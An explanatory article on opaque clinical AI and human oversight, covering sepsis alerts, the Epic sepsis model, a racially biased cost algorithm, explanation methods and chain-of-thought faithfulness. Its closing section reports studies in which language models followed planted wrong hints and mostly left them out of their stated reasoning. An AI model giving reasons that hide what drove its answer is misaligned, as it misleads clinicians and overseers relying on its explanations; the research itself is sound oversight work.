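# Opaque AI and the loss of human oversight in healthcare

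## How an AI output becomes a decision about a patient

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that takes in information about a person, such as blood results, a scan or a typed question, and returns a score, label or text that someone can act on. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse and to help read images. Insurers use it when deciding whether to pay for care, and patients describe their symptoms to chatbots. Much of this software is opaque, meaning that the people who use it, or whose care depends on it, cannot find out how it reaches its outputs. The usual safeguard is a human who checks the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, warns that a badly designed check can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the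 means to prevent it.

### Three kinds of system

A risk score condenses a health record into one number, the estimated chance that a patient has a condition or will soon develop it. Its meaning depends on what the developers chose to predict. *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence* (Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm that estimated medical need from healthcare costs. Less money typically goes to Black patients' care, so the algorithm gave them the same risk level as white patients who were considerably less sick.

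Image readers analyse scans, tissue slides or photographs of the retina. Developers once designed by hand each step that picked out an organ or an abnormality, which often took years. Deep learning now derives those steps from the data by training many-layered networks on large collections of images, which is one reason nobody can simply read the steps afterwards. Gaube and colleagues describe a typical product that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding.

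Language models can summarise a patient's notes, draft a letter or answer a question about symptoms. Their recommendations often appear as finished sentences, with no score shown. Small differences in what the user types can change the advice. Weiner and colleagues report that ChatGPT recommended emergency care for insured patients but community clinics for some uninsured patients with identical symptoms.

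Nobody has a full count of such systems. The closest available is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The FDA revised the list on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026), and Laurent counted 1,614 entries in the downloadable file the next day (*FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026) gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

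The figure understates how much AI there is in healthcare. The FDA's page for the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. The FDA also regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An insurer's software for coverage decisions, for example, would not normally appear on the list.

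Most devices on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices read medical images. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a GigHz press release about a study by the company's founder, reports that the FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 entries dated up to December 2025. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that runs on generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to verify from the list because the FDA has said only that it will explore ways of tagging such devices.

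Being on the list also doesn't show that a device helps patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for studies of every device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

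### From score to action: a sepsis alert

Take an invented hospital that runs an invented alert for sepsis, the condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. (Real products exist. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* (2026) describes TriVerity, an AI-enabled blood test that the FDA authorised in 2025 to help emergency departments triage suspected sepsis. The numbers here have nothing to do with it.)

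Every hour, the software collects heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and recent laboratory results from each patient's record, and a model turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alert only if the score is above a decision threshold, which somebody has to set beforehand. If the hospital has set the threshold at 0.30 and a patient scores 0.37, a message appears on the nurse's screen recommending an assessment for sepsis. A doctor then orders blood cultures and antibiotics, or concludes that the patient is merely feverish after surgery and dismisses the alert.

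The threshold determines how many missed cases the hospital will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also triggers alerts for more people who do not have it. Developers are also extending the software to later stages of care. BioSpace describes AI devices as moving from detection to triage, then to diagnosis and eventually to guiding treatment.

Two measures describe how well the alert performs at its threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis and both measures are 90%.

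| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert fires for 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis and misses 5. It also fires for 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis, or 95 people. Of the 140 patients with an alert, 45 (32%) have sepsis. This percentage is the alert's positive predictive value.

A reviewer needs this last number because the other two start from whether the patient is ill, which nobody at the bedside knows. The reviewer starts from the alert and has to judge how far to believe it. A doctor who has heard only that the system is "90% accurate" may think each alert means a 90% chance of sepsis, when the chance is about one in three. The same number is useful to anyone who audits the doctors. If the doctors judge well, they should dismiss roughly two alerts in three. If they confirm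 130 of the 140, they have wrongly confirmed sepsis in at least 85 patients.

The positive predictive value also changes with the patients. Writing prevalence for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, the same alert's positive predictive value falls to about 8%. In a unit where 20% have it, the value rises to 69%. Both results assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group of patients, which may not be true. A figure from the developer's test hospital can therefore mislead a reviewer elsewhere, even if all the developer's published numbers are correct.

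The alert missed five patients. No message appears for them, so a doctor won't find them by reviewing alerts, however carefully. They are among 860 unflagged patients, or one in 172, and staff will find them only through ordinary examination.

### When a human looks, and at how many cases

If the hospital connects the alert to its ordering system so that an alert can trigger a first dose of antibiotics, it can involve a human in four ways.

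Under prior review, a doctor approves each of the 140 orders before the pharmacy releases anything. Under later review of every case, the orders go out immediately and a doctor checks all 140 at the end of the shift. By then, 95 patients without sepsis may have had a dose they did not need, though the doctor can still stop the second dose. The hospital might instead review a sample, with a pharmacist checking one order in twenty. That is seven orders, of which about five will be false alarms. This may be enough to suggest that many of the alerts are false, but it does very little for the other 133 patients. The hospital could also choose to have no review at all.

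A system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a human first approving the individual case, even if someone later reviews every case.

The labels used in the literature fit these arrangements only loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in decisions as they are made, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. Above both is the human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. The paper's clinical examples do not separate these roles clearly. Its example of "in command" is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks in a trial, which is a form of prior review. Its example of "on the loop" is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes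 on the ones it cannot handle. Because the software selects what the human sees, no one sees an error it makes without any sign of difficulty, whereas a random sample might include it. Oversight is therefore easier to assess by asking when a human reviews cases, and which ones, than by asking whether there is a human in the loop.

Different people may also carry out the oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors performance over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their head-scan example, the radiologist who reads images with the tool's help is part of the task being overseen. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer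 who monitors the tool for declining performance. A hospital that relies only on the first radiologist for oversight has not filled either of those roles.

Prior review is, on paper, the strongest of the four arrangements, but it is slow, and Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that the delay may itself cause harm in an emergency. How much it protects patients depends on the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Oversight is meaningful for patients when the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to reach a different decision from the AI's, and sometimes does. A doctor who has forty seconds per alert and does not know that two in three are false does not meet this standard, nor does one with automation bias, the tendency to follow an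 automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

### Three meanings of transparency

People who call for transparency in medical AI may want to know that AI was used, how well it works and for whom, or why it gave a particular output. For the sepsis alert, a line on the admission form saying that the hospital uses software to watch for sepsis would meet the first demand. The 32% figure, preferably broken down by ward and patient group, would meet the second. The third would require explaining why this patient scored 0.37, for instance that a fast heart rate and a high white-cell count raised the score.

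A hospital can supply any one of these kinds of information without the others. The reviewing doctor needs the accuracy figure to know how often to doubt an alert, but the 32% cannot show which 45 of the 140 are the real cases. To judge that, the doctor can examine the patient and, if the reasons for the alert are available and true, consider those too. The patient may care most about being told that software played a part, since someone who does not know that has no reason to ask about the rest.

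Weiner and colleagues instead distinguish transparency about data, the algorithm, the development process and how the system generates its results. Their scheme suits a developer or an auditor. None of its four parts covers telling the patient that AI was involved, and they consider it an open problem whether an organisation must disclose its use of AI.

The FDA's list of medical devices that use AI provides only partial transparency. The agency presents it as a way for clinicians and patients to identify these devices, but it does not show what happened in an individual patient's care. Each entry links to a summary of the device's safety and effectiveness, though the FDA notes that these summaries leave out most of the information a manufacturer may submit. The list does not cover why a device gave a particular output.

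### Control and intelligibility in the WHO's guidance

Internationally, the demand that clinical AI be intelligible and under human control goes back to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2019 its Director-General convened specialists in ethics, law, human rights and digital technology, and in June 2021 the WHO published its first global report on AI in health, with six principles. The first is to protect human autonomy. According to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021), this means that people stay in control of medical decisions. Another is to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", in the wording of the ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, which endorsed the same six principles a year later. The other four concern safety and the public interest, accountability, equity, and sustainability.

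To oversee the sepsis alert, a doctor needs both information about it and the authority to overrule it. Without that information, the doctor can only guess when to overrule the alert, and even a doctor who understands it perfectly can only watch if they cannot stop the order.

The WHO followed the report with a document on regulation in 2023 and, in January 2024, guidance on large multi-modal models, the family of generative systems that includes today's chatbots, although WHO's *Artificial intelligence* page now dates that guidance to 25 March 2025. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance makes over 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers, and covers five areas of use, including clinical care, patients' own enquiries and clerical work. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health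 research* (2026) is about how ethics committees should review studies that involve AI.

The guidance lists familiar risks of using AI in diagnosis and clinical care, such as false or biased answers. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), it also lists automation bias and the degradation of physicians' skills. Those two risks matter directly for the 2021 principle because it relies on a doctor who is able and willing to disagree with the machine.

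## Why clinical AI is hard to see into

A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert may want to know how the software arrived at its score, but often nobody in the hospital can explain it. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons for this. The company that built the system may keep its workings secret, the person who wants to understand it may lack the technical training, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its developers. A fourth reason in clinical settings is that what people know about a system becomes outdated when the vendor updates the software or the hospital starts treating different patients.

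### What each cause would take to fix

A company can end secrecy by publishing its method or by showing it to independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Publication does little for readers who cannot follow the method, and who need a plain-language account or a colleague with the right skills. Clinicians are often among them. *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies and found that doctors had trouble explaining the results of opaque systems to patients.

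Complexity is harder to fix, because a deep network may contain millions of numerical weights, and a hospital that had all of them would still not know why a patient scored 0.37. The developer can build a simpler model or apply an explanation method, which indicates afterwards what drove an output. Systems also change over time, so they need repeated measurement, since even a complete description can become outdated.

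Language models usually combine all of these causes. Their developers seldom publish the full training text, so a hospital cannot check whether advice on antibiotic doses reflects current guidelines, or whether the exam questions in a published test were already in that text. A model's answer can also change with the wording of a question, whereas a conventional risk score always gives the same number for the same blood results. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so even an identical question can get a different answer. Anyone testing such a model has to try many phrasings, several times each.

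### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a proprietary sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item of information by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. A statistician with the list of weights could have followed the whole calculation. The opacity therefore came from commercial secrecy, and Epic could have removed it without changing the model.

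Researchers at the University of Michigan instead tested the model from outside, using external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places other than those where its developers built it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) analysed 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. They took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

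Wong and colleagues judged the Epic Sepsis Model mainly by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis higher than one without. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the developer's own figure. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised frequent false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

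Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The timing of sepsis matters as much as its presence, because a warning is no use once the doctor has started treatment. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, which can make a model look accurate in testing when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection.

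Epic could have discovered at any time that its sepsis model was missing patients, and so could any hospital that had stored the scores with their times and compared them with a clinical definition of sepsis. This didn't require the model's formula, though outsiders would have needed it to work out exactly why the model missed patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that later validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

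### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 66 features of the patient's record. This model is harder to interpret than the first version, so it is opaque because of its complexity as well as its secrecy.

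It is also better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model and was using it on real patients. The second version outperformed the first at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. (The paper's reference for Epic's figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two of the company's employees.)

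To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
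| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

In the last two columns, the positive predictive value counts each flagged hospital encounter once, however many alerts it produced, while the alert count includes every score above the threshold as a separate alert. Each alert is then checked for whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Hospitals also cannot simply copy one another's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

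These figures may overstate the model's performance. Doctors could see the alerts, and an alert may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then counted as signs of sepsis. The researchers consider this less likely because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and all four systems already used alerts from the first version. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, since the model cannot produce reliable scores for them. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

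Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem of doctors reacting to alerts by studying the second version while it ran silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. In their preprint, which covers 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, they calculated the model's accuracy in two ways. The usual method takes one score per hospitalisation, using the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The other method tests repeated scores from each stay against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. On the same patients, this gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that knows only the first result could badly underestimate the work the alerts will create.

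The two 2026 studies also differ on how to reduce that work. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period, which substantially cut the number of alerts in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts. They tested an untuned model in one regional system, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. A hospital would still be wise to measure how silencing affects missed cases before relying on it.

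As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Performance drift

A model can behave differently a few months after a hospital has carefully validated it. Researchers call a change in accuracy over time performance drift. One common cause is dataset shift, in which the patients no longer resemble those in the model's training data.

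The first Epic model went through an abrupt change of this kind in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients triggered one. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts a day, and the share had risen to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

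The researchers did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But staff had more alerts to deal with, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections. Antibiotics that make sense for a bacterial infection may be wrong for a patient with a virus.

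The fault, if there was one, came from change over time, so publishing the formula in 2018 would not have revealed it. The nurses who received the alerts could detect it, and so could anyone at the hospital who counted the alerts each day, which required no access to the model. Working out whether accuracy had also fallen would have required recent patient outcomes, and someone with the authority to switch the alerts off in the meantime.

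### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), examined the algorithm that estimated patients' medical need from their healthcare costs. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

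The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same care costs, but the Black patients had more chronic illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

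Both results can be true because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs could not prevent the disparity. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Secrecy was the main cause of opacity here, and complexity mattered much less. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep such algorithms proprietary, so independent researchers can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. They could identify the cause in this case because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was built to predict, along with the patients' health records. The decisive fact, that the score predicted next year's spending, is easy to understand, though a manager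 without statistical training might not see what it meant for Black patients.

The manufacturer, or any health system that held both the scores and the medical records, could have found the fault by comparing the scores with measures of illness, broken down by race. The usual accuracy tests would not have revealed it. The Society of Actuaries, for example, had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Doctors' involvement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the prediction target had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first and 26.7% under the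 second.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several types of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk ones to hospital. A neural network was the most accurate, but the team judged it unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explained in a keynote that they rejected the neural network because another model, made of readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

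People with asthma really were less likely to die of pneumonia, because doctors regarded them as being in great danger, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. They also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that sent them home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The neural network had trained on the same data, and nobody could read it to check for this rule or others like it.

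Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read and check its full calculation. They used a generalised additive model, which has this basic form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each function f gives the contribution of one factor, and a reader can plot it separately. If the asthma term lowers the total, anyone looking at the plot can see and question this, and the developers can edit or remove the term. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reported that the model again associated asthma with lower risk, along with a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway.

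The neural network was opaque because it was complex. Its developers had full access to it and still could not see what it had learned. A better accuracy test would not have exposed the fault, because patients with asthma in the test data did die less often, and a model scored higher for predicting this. Caruana notes that the model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know what will happen if that care changes. Finding the problem before it harmed anyone required both a readable model and someone with enough medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous.

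A readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one, but the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks the researchers had trained on the same data in the 1990s, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Those networks are old, however, and the records contained factors that already had names, such as "asthma" and "age". A scan consists of pixels that have no medical meaning individually, so a radiologist would learn very little from a plot for each one. Developers of image readers therefore tend to keep the deep network and add an explanation method.

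## What explanation methods show and where they fail

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output, and plausible if a doctor would find its reasons sensible, whether or not they affected the output. A doctor can judge plausibility at a glance, but checking faithfulness takes an experiment on the model, such as changing the input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

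### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. In the simplest version, software takes a patient's X-ray and the network's score for one finding, such as pneumonia. For every pixel, it calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker:

heat map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score. The software then colours the pixels with the largest values. Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network, where each value summarises a patch of the image. It therefore colours broad regions instead of scattered dots.

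A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network, but not how the network used them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with a picture of a dog for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower left lung can't tell from the map whether the network detected pneumonia there or reacted to a scar or a wire.

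In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend at all on what a network has learned. First they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map at each stage. Then they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

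Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the model's weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained model. Maps from some other methods could mislead a viewer, because the outline of a bird remained visible after randomisation even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing. Even a pass does not prove that a map is faithful, and the textbook-style *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the tests as a minimum that any explanation method should meet.

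Other researchers have compared heat maps with the areas that radiologists mark as abnormal. Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods against networks trained to locate abnormalities. All eight failed at least one of the team's criteria and located abnormalities less well than the specialised networks. Most were also less repeatable than those networks, so retraining the network being explained could move the coloured region. Five failed the random-weights test on one set of images, and two failed it on another. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. All seven did worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, and its shortfall was largest for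 small or irregularly shaped findings.

A heat map may match a radiologist's outline poorly because it misrepresents the network, or because the network really relied on something outside the diseased area. In the second case, a faithful map should differ from the outline. These comparisons therefore measure how well heat maps locate disease, and are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. For a hospital that wants to know where the abnormality is, Arun and colleagues recommend using a model trained to locate it.

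### Shapley values

Risk scores usually have named inputs, such as age or lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is widely used to explain these models. It estimates Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. In SHAP, the players are the patient's inputs and the payoff is the change in the model's prediction.

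The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i. There are n features in total, |S| of them in the group, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk from adding feature i to the group. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orders of the features in which the features before i are exactly those in S.

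Suppose that an invented sepsis model uses only lactate and age, and gives these risks for one patient:

| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 |
| Age only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Two features can come in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Lactate raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30 if it comes first and from 0.20 to 0.50 if it comes second.

Lactate: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

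Age: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Lactate alone adds 0.20 and age alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the patient has both this lactate level and this age, and the formula gives half of it to each. A doctor who sees only "lactate 0.25, age 0.15" cannot tell that the combination matters.

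The calculation also depends on how the software handles an unknown feature. Software commonly replaces the missing value with values from other patients and averages the predictions, so a different comparison group can produce different Shapley values for the same patient. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature. Epic's second sepsis model, with 66 features, would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so in practice software uses sampling or mathematical shortcuts.

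Even exact Shapley values describe only the model. They do not show that high lactate caused the patient's illness, or that lowering it would reduce the risk by 0.25. Clinicians may still infer a cause from such an explanation. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, lists this danger among the drawbacks of explainability. Shapley values could also have shown accurately that asthma lowered the score in the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, but this would not have made the score any less dangerous.

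The values also don't show whether the prediction is correct or whether the model suits this patient. They would still add up if the true risk were 0.05. If the developers had trained the model only on adults and a hospital used it on a child, the software would still produce a list of contributions.

A list of contributions may also fail to persuade its readers. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which adding a list of the most important features did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI's suggestion. Several participants said that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. An implausible factor could come from a faulty model or reflect a real pattern that doctors have not noticed, and doctors cannot tell which from the list alone.

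### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had your lactate been lower, there would have been no alert". To find one, software searches among altered versions of the patient's record:

find the x′ closest to x for which risk(x′) < threshold

Here x is the real record and x′ is the altered one. Suppose the patient in the worked example has a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and the alert threshold is 0.30. The software lowers the lactate step by step until the predicted risk falls below 0.30, perhaps at 2.3 mmol/L. Anyone with access to the model can enter the altered value and check the result, so a counterfactual can describe the model accurately even if nobody can read its internal calculation.

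But a patient can have many counterfactuals. In a model with more inputs, a lower heart rate, or a slight fall in both heart rate and temperature, might also have prevented the alert. To decide which change is smallest, the developers have to choose how many heartbeats a minute count as equivalent to one unit of lactate. They also have to exclude useless answers, such as telling an 80-year-old that there would have been no alert at age 50.

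A counterfactual can also mislead a doctor about treatment. Lowering the lactate would silence the alert, but it might do nothing about the infection. Rudin adds that counterfactuals do not help people combine a score with information outside the database. If a patient's daughter says he has been confused since morning, and the model has no input for confusion, the doctor cannot tell from the lactate counterfactual how much higher the risk should be.

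For scans, a second network can generate a counterfactual image, an altered version that the classifier would label differently, for a viewer to compare with the original. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two other methods. People shown counterfactuals scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is only an advantage if the model is reliable.

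### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, without added software. Developers and users often have it write out steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. These steps resemble a doctor's reasoning, but they are also model output and may differ from the calculation that produced the answer. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested for such differences on medical questions.

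*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

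An answer that stays the same when one reasoning step is removed is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it may seem, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and an X-ray would probably keep the diagnosis without the fever, even though the fever was a real reason for it. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which they treat as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and only eight incorrectly, so its correction rate is based on just those eight, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall when text was missing.

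Their test with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, but followed it about as often as the others. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might influence a model in the same way, and the doctor would then read medical reasons for an answer that came from the letter.

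Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark in which Ji and colleagues used seven kinds of hint to measure whether models admitted to using a hint and whether they resisted misleading ones. No model combined safety and performance well. Researchers disagree about what such tests show. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out a hint the model used is still incomplete, though, and a reviewer would want to know about any influence that large.

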